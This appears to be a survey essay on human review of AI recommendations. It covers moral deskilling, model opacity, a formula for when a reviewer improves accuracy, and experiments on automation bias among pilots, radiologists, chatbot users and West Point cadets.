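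A reviewer may not need to have done the original job. An editor can recognise a weak chapter without having written a novel. Reviewing can also give officers practice if they write down their own judgement before seeing the system's and later learn what happened. Vallor's claim is more plausible if it means that reviewers need practice and feedback on the same kind of question. A supervisor who has a fraction of a second to veto a strike does not get that practice or feedback.

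Vallor thinks the loss of moral skill would matter even if machines made better decisions than soldiers, although she accepts that fewer civilian deaths would count in the machines' favour. She treats whether a particular technology deskills people as an empirical question. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, Vallor (2015) adds that technology could also build moral skills, but that market and cultural forces do not currently favour this. In her earlier paper, she suggests software that would point out morally important features of a battlefield and leave the decision to soldiers.

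Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, disagrees with Vallor about where the loss occurs, arguing that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by preventing individuals from developing the right traits. If so, better training for officers will not be enough. An officer with excellent judgement may still approve an attack on a clinic because the army has closed the office that used to confirm who occupied a building.

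### Models that nobody can read

In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguishes three causes of opacity. A company may keep its algorithm secret, the person looking at it may not have the training to read it, or the model may work in a way that does not fit human reasoning. A court can order a company to disclose its code, and a course can teach someone to read it, but neither would remove the third cause.

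Time is another obstacle. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that developers may retrain a model every few weeks or months. An engineer who could in principle work through all the model's connections might not finish before a new version replaced it.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues that designers often don't need black box models. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*, she describes a short list of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, using only age, sex and the number of previous offences. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that some American courts use. If a prediction was based on four previous offences and the defendant had only two, a defence lawyer could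 see the error and object.

Rudin objects to leaving a model opaque and adding a second, simpler model to explain it. The second model must differ from the first in some cases, or it could replace the first. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanation misdescribes the original in the other 10%, and the operator doesn't know which cases those are.

Her case is easiest to make for data that fits in a table. Nobody can write three rules for finding a polyp in an image, although Rudin's group has built image models that compare parts of a picture with known examples. Readable rules also wouldn't expose a false record like the barracks entry.

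### When a check improves decisions

According to these arguments, a reviewer may miss errors. But having a reviewer may still be better than having none, even if she misses most of them. A reviewer who catches many errors may also make the decisions worse by rejecting some good advice.

Consider a choice between two options, such as paying a claim or refusing it. The system recommends the right option with probability p. The reviewer overrides wrong advice at rate d and right advice at rate f. With only two options, overriding wrong advice always leads to the right decision, so the pair is right with probability

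p(1 − f) + (1 − p)d

The first term covers the right advice that she accepts, and the second covers the wrong advice that she corrects. The system alone would be right with probability p, so she improves accuracy only if (1 − p)d is greater than pf. In other words:

d/f > p/(1 − p)

The right-hand side is the odds that the system is correct. If the system is correct nine times in ten, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one.

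Suppose an operator overrides 40% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones, a ratio of eight. In 10,000 cases, the system gives 1,000 wrong recommendations, and she corrects 400 of them. But she also overturns 450 of the 9,000 right ones. Together they make 8,950 right decisions, while the system alone would have made 9,000. She may never notice that her overrides lower accuracy, because she can point to 400 real mistakes she caught.

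If the system is right 99% of the time, the ratio must exceed 99. The same reviewer would now correct 40 errors and create 495. Even a reviewer who caught every error would reduce accuracy if she overrode more than about 1% of the correct recommendations.

A reviewer can sometimes help more by overriding advice less often. Suppose a second reviewer overrides advice only when something plainly contradicts it. He catches 10% of the errors but rejects only 0.2% of the right recommendations, a ratio of 50. With the 90% system, he raises the number of right decisions from 9,000 to 9,082.

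So far both kinds of mistake have counted equally. Let acting on wrong advice cost k times as much as rejecting right advice. The check then reduces the total cost if

d/f > p/((1 − p)k)

If k is 10 and the system is right 90% of the time, the ratio only has to exceed 0.9. The table shows the results for 10,000 cases. One unit is the loss from rejecting one right recommendation.

| System's accuracy | Reviewer | Errors corrected | Right advice overturned | Right decisions | Cost if k = 10 |
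|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | None | 0 | 0 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| 90% | First (d = 0.4, f = 0.05) | 400 | 450 | 8,950 | 6,450 |
| 90% | Second (d = 0.1, f = 0.002) | 100 | 18 | 9,082 | 9,018 |
| 99% | None | 0 | 0 | 9,900 | 1,000 |
| 99% | First (d = 0.4, f = 0.05) | 40 | 495 | 9,445 | 1,095 |
| 99% | Second (d = 0.1, f = 0.002) | 10 | 20 | 9,890 | 920 |

With the 90% system, the first reviewer makes slightly more mistakes than the system would alone but cuts the cost by more than a third. With the 99% system, she cuts the cost only if k is above about 12.4.

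The first reviewer may reduce losses partly through caution rather than skill. If k is 10, an office that rejected every recommendation of the 90% system would lose 9,000, which is less than it would lose by accepting them all. The first reviewer's losses are much lower than 9,000, so she does distinguish good advice from bad. The second reviewer's losses are 9,018, slightly more than the office would lose by rejecting everything.

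Rejecting correct advice can also do more harm than accepting wrong advice. If a ship's crew rejects a correct warning of an incoming missile, they may die, while accepting a wrong warning may only waste an interceptor. Then k is below one, and a reviewer has to be even more discriminating than the first inequality requires. Choosing among many options is also harder, because a planner who rejects a bad route may pick another bad one. If he finds the right route only half the time after rejecting a wrong one, his ratio has to be twice as high.

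This partly answers Bainbridge's question about whose judgement to accept. A reviewer who is less accurate than the system overall can still improve its decisions if she has information it lacks and objects only because of that information. For example, a caseworker who would misjudge a third of all claims on her own may know that the local factory closed last month, which explains why so many people suddenly reported lower incomes.

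But her rates may change when the system improves. If Endsley is right that operators pay less attention to a more reliable system, d falls as the required ratio rises. A reviewer who improved decisions with last year's version might make them worse with this year's, though only measurements of real reviewers can show whether that happens.

### Relying on a proven record

The philosopher Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, defends relying on an accurate system even when nobody can follow its reasoning. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. They had good reason to use both drugs because patients benefited. London thinks proof of accuracy should usually matter more than an explanation, provided hospitals use a system only for tasks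 it has been tested on.

People rely on instruments and experts they don't fully understand. A pilot in thick cloud should trust the instruments over his own sense of balance, even if he couldn't build or repair them. A patient may not understand a surgeon's reasoning but can ask how many such operations the surgeon has done and how they turned out. An experienced radiologist may be unable to say exactly why a shadow looks wrong, so a rule against relying on opaque judgement would exclude much human expertise.

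Durán and Jongsma (2021) develop this position in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, arguing that doctors can have good reason to believe a system's output if the process that produced it is reliable. Evidence of reliability can come from tests against known results, checks that the results hold up when conditions vary, the history of similar systems and expert knowledge. None of this requires anyone to trace how the system reached a particular output. Wood and colleagues also point to a 2024 paper by Fritz that defends deferring to decision-support systems under certain conditions.

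Durán and Jongsma think a reliable output is not enough to decide what to do. A system might correctly predict that a tumour will grow slowly, but the doctor still has to ask whether an 85-year-old patient wants an operation.

On this view, much of the checking happens before the operator sees a case. A hospital can test the software on thousands of past scans and keep comparing its output with later diagnoses. The doctor then needs to know whether this patient and scanner resemble those in the tests. That requires knowing when the system is reliable, but not why it drew a box in a particular place.

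The disagreement between Rudin and the defenders of proven reliability depends largely on the kind of errors that remain. If they are scattered among cases with no visible sign, reading the model's reasons will not reveal them, and its record is the best guide. But if a clerk mistypes a defendant's number of offences, a readable rule would let the lawyer find the mistake, while a record of 95% accuracy would not help that defendant. A court might therefore need a readable model more than a laboratory does when measuring thousands of blood samples under controlled conditions.

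### Where track records fall short

A system for rare emergencies may never build much of a track record. If it handles 20 cases without a mistake, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. Showing with 95% confidence that it makes fewer than one error in 1,000 cases would take about 3,000 cases in a row without an error. A large hospital might collect that many scans in months, but a country may go decades without facing a missile attack. Engineers can simulate attacks, but only the kinds they think of.

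Such a short record also makes it hard to know whether a reviewer is useful. After 20 successes in 20 cases, the system might be right 86% of the time or 99.9%. A reviewer would need a ratio of just over 6 to improve the system's accuracy in the first case, and 999 in the second.

A system's long record may not apply to new conditions. The Air Force program that seemed to be right 90% of the time but was closer to 25% is an extreme example. At 25%, a reviewer would improve accuracy by rejecting recommendations at random. Perhaps more often, a system works well except in a small share of unusual cases. Suppose it is right 99% of the time in 9,800 ordinary cases and 50% of the time in 200 unusual ones. If the first reviewer from the table checks only the unusual cases, she corrects 40 errors and creates 5, a gain of 35 right decisions. If she checks every case, the overall result is a loss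 of about 411 right decisions, because she creates far more errors than she corrects in the ordinary cases.

She would therefore do better to spend her effort on recognising unusual cases than on reviewing every case. This is a much smaller task than following the model's reasoning, but it may still be difficult because changes in conditions aren't always visible. If a hospital replaces a scanner, the new images may look the same to a doctor but change the software's output.

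A system's record is less useful when an enemy can adapt to it. A thermometer's record is useful partly because nobody is trying to make it give wrong readings. An army that learns how an opponent's software identifies tanks can build decoys or change its tanks' outlines, and the software's success in last month's fighting may then be a poor guide to how it will do next month. Decoys may also fool human reviewers, so the weakness of old records is not necessarily a reason to trust people more.

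A system's track record can be unreliable because nobody independently confirmed the outcomes. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) warns that armed forces may learn about the effects of an operation through the same data systems that recommended it. For example, software might treat a silent phone as evidence that its owner is dead. If the owner drops the phone and escapes while the strike kills a neighbour, the system will record a success. The essay does not measure how often this happens, but anyone who claims that a military system is accurate should explain how the results were confirmed.

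Developers' own figures may not settle the question either. Wood and colleagues discuss a South Korean anti-tank missile whose image-recognition software was reportedly trained on more than 800,000 frames. At film's usual 24 frames per second, that is only a little over nine hours. They ask whether that is enough for a weapon that may kill people, though they accept that the developers probably chose the images carefully. But the number of images is weak evidence for or against the software's reliability. Results from realistic tests on vehicles that were not in the training images would be more useful.

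The same paper argues that objections to one kind of military AI may not apply to another. With an autonomous weapon, the main concerns are often how reliable and predictable it is, since no operator approves each target. A program that transcribes intercepted calls may get a local expression wrong, but fluent speakers can check thousands of its transcripts against the recordings. A program that nominates people as targets could make the same mistake, but someone may die as a result, and it may be much harder to establish afterwards whether that person was a fighter. An army could reasonably rely on the transcription program's record but not on the targeting program's.

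### Practical judgement with opaque systems

Wood and Rebera argue that people can use opaque systems responsibly without following how they work. In one of their examples, security software flags a person as a threat for reasons that nobody can see. A guard watches the video, sees that the person is unarmed and takes no action. He catches the error without learning anything about the software because he has another source of information and enough time to use it.

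They also think people notice things that nobody can write down as rules. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier who is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. He may be a lawful target, but someone who sees him might still hesitate to kill him. To work well with a system, an operator has to get to know it, much as an animal handler learns to recognise when a dog is tired or confused.

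The comparison with a dog handler has limits, because the handler sees the same dog every day and quickly learns whether he has read it correctly. A targeting officer may work with software that has changed since last month and may never learn whether a recommendation was right. She could grow more confident in her feel for the system without getting better at predicting its mistakes.

Wood and Rebera do not want commanders to rely on opaque systems routinely. They argue that, by default, a commander should not use one unless it clearly improves matters, and should first consider simpler software or other people. They treat judgement as a limited resource that tiredness and overload can exhaust. For example, a commander who can handle the present attack but not a second one might let software intercept incoming missiles so that she can concentrate on other decisions. But they say she should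 not use the system if she doesn't understand it well enough to set sensible limits on it.

This advice depends on commanders knowing how much judgement they have left. Endsley found that people are poor at assessing their own awareness, which suggests that many commanders may not know. Wood and Rebera partly address this problem by having superiors restrict what subordinates may use, but the superiors may be just as tired.

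They answer the worry about deskilling by saying that a commander who delegates only when necessary will still make most decisions herself. If she has delegated properly, they say, she should have almost no capacity for judgement left at the end of the day. Making that many decisions would keep her in practice, but it would leave her little capacity to deal with an unexpected attack that evening.

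They admit they have no sure remedy when a commander always hands over the same task first. If that task is identifying incoming drones, she may stay good at everything else but gradually lose the ability to tell a drone from a friendly aircraft, which she will need when the system fails.

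## Laboratory experiments on catching wrong advice

A reviewer improves on an accurate system only if she overrides wrong advice at a much higher rate than correct advice. Experiments with planted errors can measure both rates, and the standard design also compares people's accuracy on the same cases with and without advice.

Results are easy to misread if an experiment doesn't also test people without advice. Suppose people get 60% of cases right alone, 80% with correct advice and 45% with wrong advice. The wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 15 percentage points. An experiment that tested people only with advice would show a 35-point gap between correct and wrong advice, but 20 of those points are the benefit of the correct advice.

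Counting how often people agree with wrong advice overstates the advice's influence, because some of them would have made the same mistake without it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, for example, counts a trainee radiologist's answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion.

### False prompts in a simulated cockpit

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared 80 students on a simulated flight task, half of them with an automated aid and half without. The students used a joystick to keep a target centred, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched four gauges. The aid announced events and told students what to press. The experimenters told the students who had it that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. Out of 100 events,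 the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all of them.

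On average, the students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time, so people can follow a system even when they doubt it.

The aided group in the 1999 paper scored higher overall. The abstract's statement that people without the aid did better is true of the 12 events on which the aid failed. The averages below are calculated from the figures in Skitka's NASA report.

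| What the aid did | Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong prompt | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

A student who only followed the aid would have handled 88 events correctly. The aided students averaged 88.7, so their own judgement added less than one correct response per 100 events. They correctly handled almost six events on which the aid failed, but mishandled about five that it had correctly signalled.

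Professional pilots made similar mistakes. On simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a fire, yet virtually all shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that pilots in simulated flights also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Operators' accounts of what they checked may therefore be unreliable.

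Which part of the job the software does also matters. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, most of them with students, ranked versions of each system by how much they automated. The more a system automated, the worse people generally did when it broke down and they had to take over, which fits the lumberjack effect that Endsley describes. The rank correlation between automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.34, where −1 means that more automation always went with worse performance. It was −0.90 in experiments comparing software that only gathered or analysed information with software that also selected an action.

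That last figure appears to rest on two experiments. A breakdown is also easier to notice than wrong advice. In a separate experiment on diagnosing faults, an aid that gave wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than one that stopped working. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the same 18 studies, doubt that anyone can use experimental data to predict how people will perform with a reasonably complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones.

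### Doctors reading scans

Radiologists rate mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. For *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside ratings said to come from a new AI system, which did not exist. The first 10 ratings were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

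| Radiologists | Suggested rating correct | Suggested rating wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists never worked without suggested ratings, so these gaps include the benefit of the correct ones. The figures don't show how much harm the wrong ratings did, but there was almost certainly some, since very experienced radiologists would be unlikely to get fewer than half right alone.

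Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. Of the scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each group's percentage with AI is based on only 30 ratings, so a larger experiment might find that false marks mislead very experienced readers too.

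More recent work has used real mistakes made by a commercial AI tool. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged the mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with the tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the results, which appeared in July 2026. On 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. But on 14 healthy cases where the tool raised a false alarm, they correctly cleared 39% with it, up from 21% alone.

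Automation bias could explain the first result but not the second. The tool gave each mark a suspicion score, and a low score may have reassured readers. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without the tool, but only two did when it displayed marks with scores of 35% and 10%.

Another possibility is that the readers called fewer women back in the second round, for whatever reason, and so caught fewer cancers and cleared more healthy women. The results don't rule this out, because everyone did the unaided round first.

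The eye tracker recorded only small changes. On cancers that the tool had missed, readers' gaze rested on a spot for 0.54 seconds on average, compared with 0.56 seconds when they worked alone. This difference seems too small to explain so many missed cancers, so some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

AI can also draw attention to the right place. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. With AI, they detected cancer more accurately overall and spent more time examining areas that contained real lesions, although their average sensitivity and specificity did not clearly change.

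People who form their own opinion first can still be swayed by wrong advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, who manipulated an AI system's output. Radiologists followed the AI's wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases (36%) when they saw its answer first. When they read the scan first, they still changed a correct reading to match the wrong advice in 61 of 180 cases (34%).

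People who change their minds are not always deferring to the system. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists who changed a rating after seeing AI output said about equally often that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When they changed only how confident they were, trust in the AI was the main reason.

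### Advice that is hard to check

Prescribing software can warn a clinician about a dangerous dose or combination of drugs. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants acted on wrong alerts and missed errors when the software gave no alert. They made far fewer errors when it warned them correctly. Neither complex tasks nor interruptions affected automation bias, though the researchers had expected both to make it worse. They concluded that clinicians need to be able to verify an alert to know whether it is correct.

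Some advice is much harder to verify than other advice. The students in the flight simulator could quickly check a gauge that showed clearly whether the advice was right. A radiologist who doubts an AI's rating can only look at the same image again, and she may have wanted advice because she was unsure about that image.

But difficulty can't be the whole explanation. If it were, the students should have caught nearly all the wrong instructions. Perhaps they didn't look at the gauges, or looked but believed the aid instead.

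Like Endsley, *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* links missed errors to reliable systems. It also links them to doing several tasks at once and to being at the end of a shift. The effect of multitasking is hard to reconcile with the prescribing experiment, in which interruptions made no difference.

The more reliable a system is, the more time an operator must spend on checks to find each error. Suppose each check takes five minutes and reveals any error. If the system is wrong once in ten cases, the operator spends 50 minutes on checks for each error she finds. If it is wrong once in 200, she spends more than 16 hours. People therefore have the least reason to check advice that is both reliable and slow to verify, even if a single missed error could do serious harm.

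### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a preprint from the Wharton School, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether people would follow a language model's mistakes. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which tempts people into a quick wrong answer. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5, as anyone can check by adding the two prices.

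Participants with access to the assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could use it as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half the questions and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short rationale for each answer.

In the first experiment, people without the assistant got 45.8% of the questions right. People with access to it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct, about 25 points higher than people without it, and 31.5% right when its answer was wrong, about 14 points lower. Although the assistant was wrong about half the time, people with access to it averaged about 51%, slightly better than those without it.

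Those figures include the nearly half of questions on which participants never opened the chat. When they opened it, they followed its wrong answers 80% of the time. This percentage probably overstates the assistant's influence, because people may have opened the chat mainly for questions they couldn't solve, and its wrong answer was the one many people give unaided.

Access to the assistant also made people more confident, with an average rating of 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for those without it. People whose assistant gave more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, people rated each answer separately and were about as confident when the assistant was wrong as when it was right. A supervisor who asks operators how sure they are may therefore learn little about whether the system has misled them. The ratings were still somewhat useful, because people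 were more likely to be right about the answers they felt surer of.

Wharton Executive Education (2026) quotes Shaw's view that AI "speaks with confidence" and rarely says a subject is outside its area. That may explain part of the effect, but the experiments didn't compare a confident assistant with a hesitant one.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. The table shows the share of questions they answered correctly. Frequent users are those who opened the chat at least twice.

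| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everyone, on one question without the assistant | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Frequent users, assistant right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Frequent users, assistant wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

Hurried people with a correct assistant did much better than unhurried people working alone. But under the time limit, people who opened the chat followed 67% of its right answers and 72% of its wrong ones, so they showed no sign of being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Some may have run out of time before they could enter an answer.

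In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They overrode 42% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20% in the control group. Their accuracy when the assistant was wrong rose from 31% to 46%, still far below the 64% they scored without the assistant. Because they received money and feedback together, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

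This group also rejected about 8% of the assistant's right answers, so they were a little over five times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. By the inequality given earlier, such reviewers would improve accuracy only if the assistant were right less than about 84% of the time. This figure holds only if everyone who rejects a wrong answer then finds the right one; otherwise the threshold is lower.

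Experiments with clinicians have found similar results. Greengrass describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI system. With AI, their confidence rose even when they switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one, and the rise was unjustified in about a third of cases. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* also cites a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed automation bias in their diagnoses.

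### Whether the person adds anything

People often do better with a system than without one, but an experiment must also test the system alone to show whether they improve on it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of the systems were older than today's language models.

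People with AI outperformed people alone by a Hedges' g of 0.64, a medium to large difference. Hedges' g divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores. But people with AI did worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23, a small difference.

The result depended on whether people or the AI did better at the task alone. When people did better, people and AI together outperformed either alone by 0.46. When the AI did better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's advice.

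They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design and equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people were right 69% of the time and the AI 73%, so people must have rejected at least 4 of every 73 correct recommendations. If they also corrected some of the AI's mistakes, they must have rejected even more. This is under-reliance, though not necessarily algorithm aversion.

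On the bird pictures, people raised accuracy from the AI's 73% to 90%, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors per 100. People can catch most of a system's mistakes, at least when they know the subject better than the system does. But organisations often buy a system because it is better than their staff at the task.

Language models have not reversed this pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) examined 420 papers on generative AI and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. They again did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so errors may remain.

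The second comparison used only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments didn't report how the AI performed alone. A company could learn from most of these papers that AI helps its staff, but not whether staff using the AI do better than the AI alone.

Neither meta-analysis shows that removing people would be wise. Results in the 2024 analysis varied widely between experiments, and an average score doesn't measure whether people caught the most dangerous errors. In both analyses, researchers also chose the tasks and how people and AI shared the work. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance.

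### From the laboratory to everyday work

As Sánchez noted, experiments can contain far more errors than systems in clinical use. They may exaggerate how often wrong advice would reach people at work. They may also understate how likely people are to follow any one mistake, because participants who see frequent errors have more reason to become suspicious than operators whose system has been right for months.

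Experimenters also include a far higher share of serious cases than doctors normally see. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) used equal numbers of mammograms with and without cancer to examine how such a high share affects the people reading the images. In routine screening, fewer than one woman in a hundred typically has breast cancer. A radiologist who expects cancer in every second image may search harder than one who has seen forty normal images that morning.

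Real consequences might make participants more careful, as the small payments in the Wharton study may have done. But when Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots feel accountable, their performance did not change significantly. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

Most of the experiments were also short. The students in the flight simulator spent just over an hour on the main task, and the Wharton participants answered seven questions. With months of practice, operators might learn where a system tends to fail, or they might stop checking it. What they learn depends partly on how soon they find out about mistakes. Some of the Wharton participants found out after every answer, while Taib and colleagues relied on three years of follow-up to confirm that a mammogram was normal.

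## Experiments with soldiers, officers and cadets

Most participants in the laboratory experiments were students or clinicians, and soldiers may behave differently. Soldiers learn to follow orders, so they might defer to a system that their commanders have approved. But they also learn that mistakes can kill people, so they might trust the system less than a student would.

Lawyers and ethicists who write about targeting often assume that soldiers will defer to AI. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) objects that scholars have repeated this claim until it sounds established, though hardly anyone has tested it. He adds that they overlook research in which people are reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. Brookings' *Trust but verify* similarly criticizes studies of Australian and Korean soldiers for mostly describing their attitudes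 to AI without testing what caused them.

### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

The largest experiment on a military task used civilians. In 2022, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and published the results in 2024. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. A guide showed them which wing taper, wing tips and tail to look for.

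*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes the procedure, which its authors later used with cadets. Each participant practised on five pictures and learned after each one whether the answer was right. Ten test pictures followed, each with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. The five easier pictures still showed enough to work out the answer, but some of the harder ones completely hid one of the three features.

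After the participant's first answer, an adviser gave its own identification, and the participant could keep the answer or change it. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The experimenters described it either as extensively tested or as still in testing. They also randomized whether its advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time. In one of the nine conditions, participants received no advice.

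Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. People with a little more background were the most prone to automation bias, which then levelled off among those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. If they are right, a one-hour introduction to AI might make officers rely on it too much. But the survey compared people with different backgrounds and didn't train anyone, so it can't show what effect a course would have.

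The survey also included very few experts. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. The measure of background therefore depended mostly on whether people had heard about AI, used it or written computer programs. Someone could score fairly high by following the news and using a translation app.

### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, which trains many of the US Army's future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants, who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results cover the easier trials in which the adviser was an AI.

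| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated share of wrong advice followed | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The figures in the last row are about twice as high as those in the second because they cover only the trials with wrong advice. The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all trials, about half of which had no wrong advice to follow. The 18.2% and 8.3% come from a regression, a statistical model that here adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI. A rough check gives nearly the same result. If half the trials had wrong advice, the cadets followed it in 20 of 258 (8%) and the civilians in 143 of 796 (18%). These higher figures are the better guide to how often wrong advice misled people.

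The figures for correct advice are much harder to interpret, because the paper defines following advice as changing one's answer to match it. Suppose a cadet correctly identifies an aircraft as friendly, sees that the AI also classified it as friendly, and keeps her answer. She hasn't changed her answer, so she appears to count as having rejected correct advice.

The paper says it selected trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, which would exclude her. But the totals suggest that it included every easy trial with AI advice. With five easy trials for each of 236 cadets, and AI advice in four out of nine, there should be about 524 such trials. The paper reports 516, far more than there should be if only contradictions counted.

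If about 258 of the cadets' trials had correct advice, the 229 "rejections" amount to 89% of them. Cadets are unlikely to have refused correct advice that often. More likely, most of them had already given the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed. The table therefore doesn't show how often people rejected advice that would have corrected them, and it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

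Another result suggests that the cadets had no particular aversion to algorithms. They changed their answers after 6.5% of the AI's recommendations and 6.1% of the human analyst's, not a statistically significant difference.

The cadets responded more to the experimenters' description of the adviser. They switched 8.5% of the time when told it had been extensively tested and 4.6% when told it was still in testing. (The paper's summary table gives overall switching rates about twice as high, so the comparison is more informative than the percentages.) Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. The cadets' response to what they had been told was reasonable, but responding this way helps an officer only if the description is true, and the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one.

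Cadets may also have followed wrong advice less often because they were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice pictures right, so a cadet who ignored an adviser that was right half the time would usually have done well. The civilians got 52% right, which is close to chance. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have little reason to keep their first answer, whoever contradicts it. The difference between the groups remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores, but those scores are a rough measure of skill because they were based on only five pictures.

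Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' results. Their experiment can't establish this, because people weren't randomly assigned to West Point. The academy selects its students, and 45% of the cadets invited took part, for a tiny amount of course credit. The civilians came from several countries and took the survey in 2022, before chatbots became common. The researchers argue that the three-year gap matters little because identifying an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, but trust in an AI adviser might well have changed in that time.

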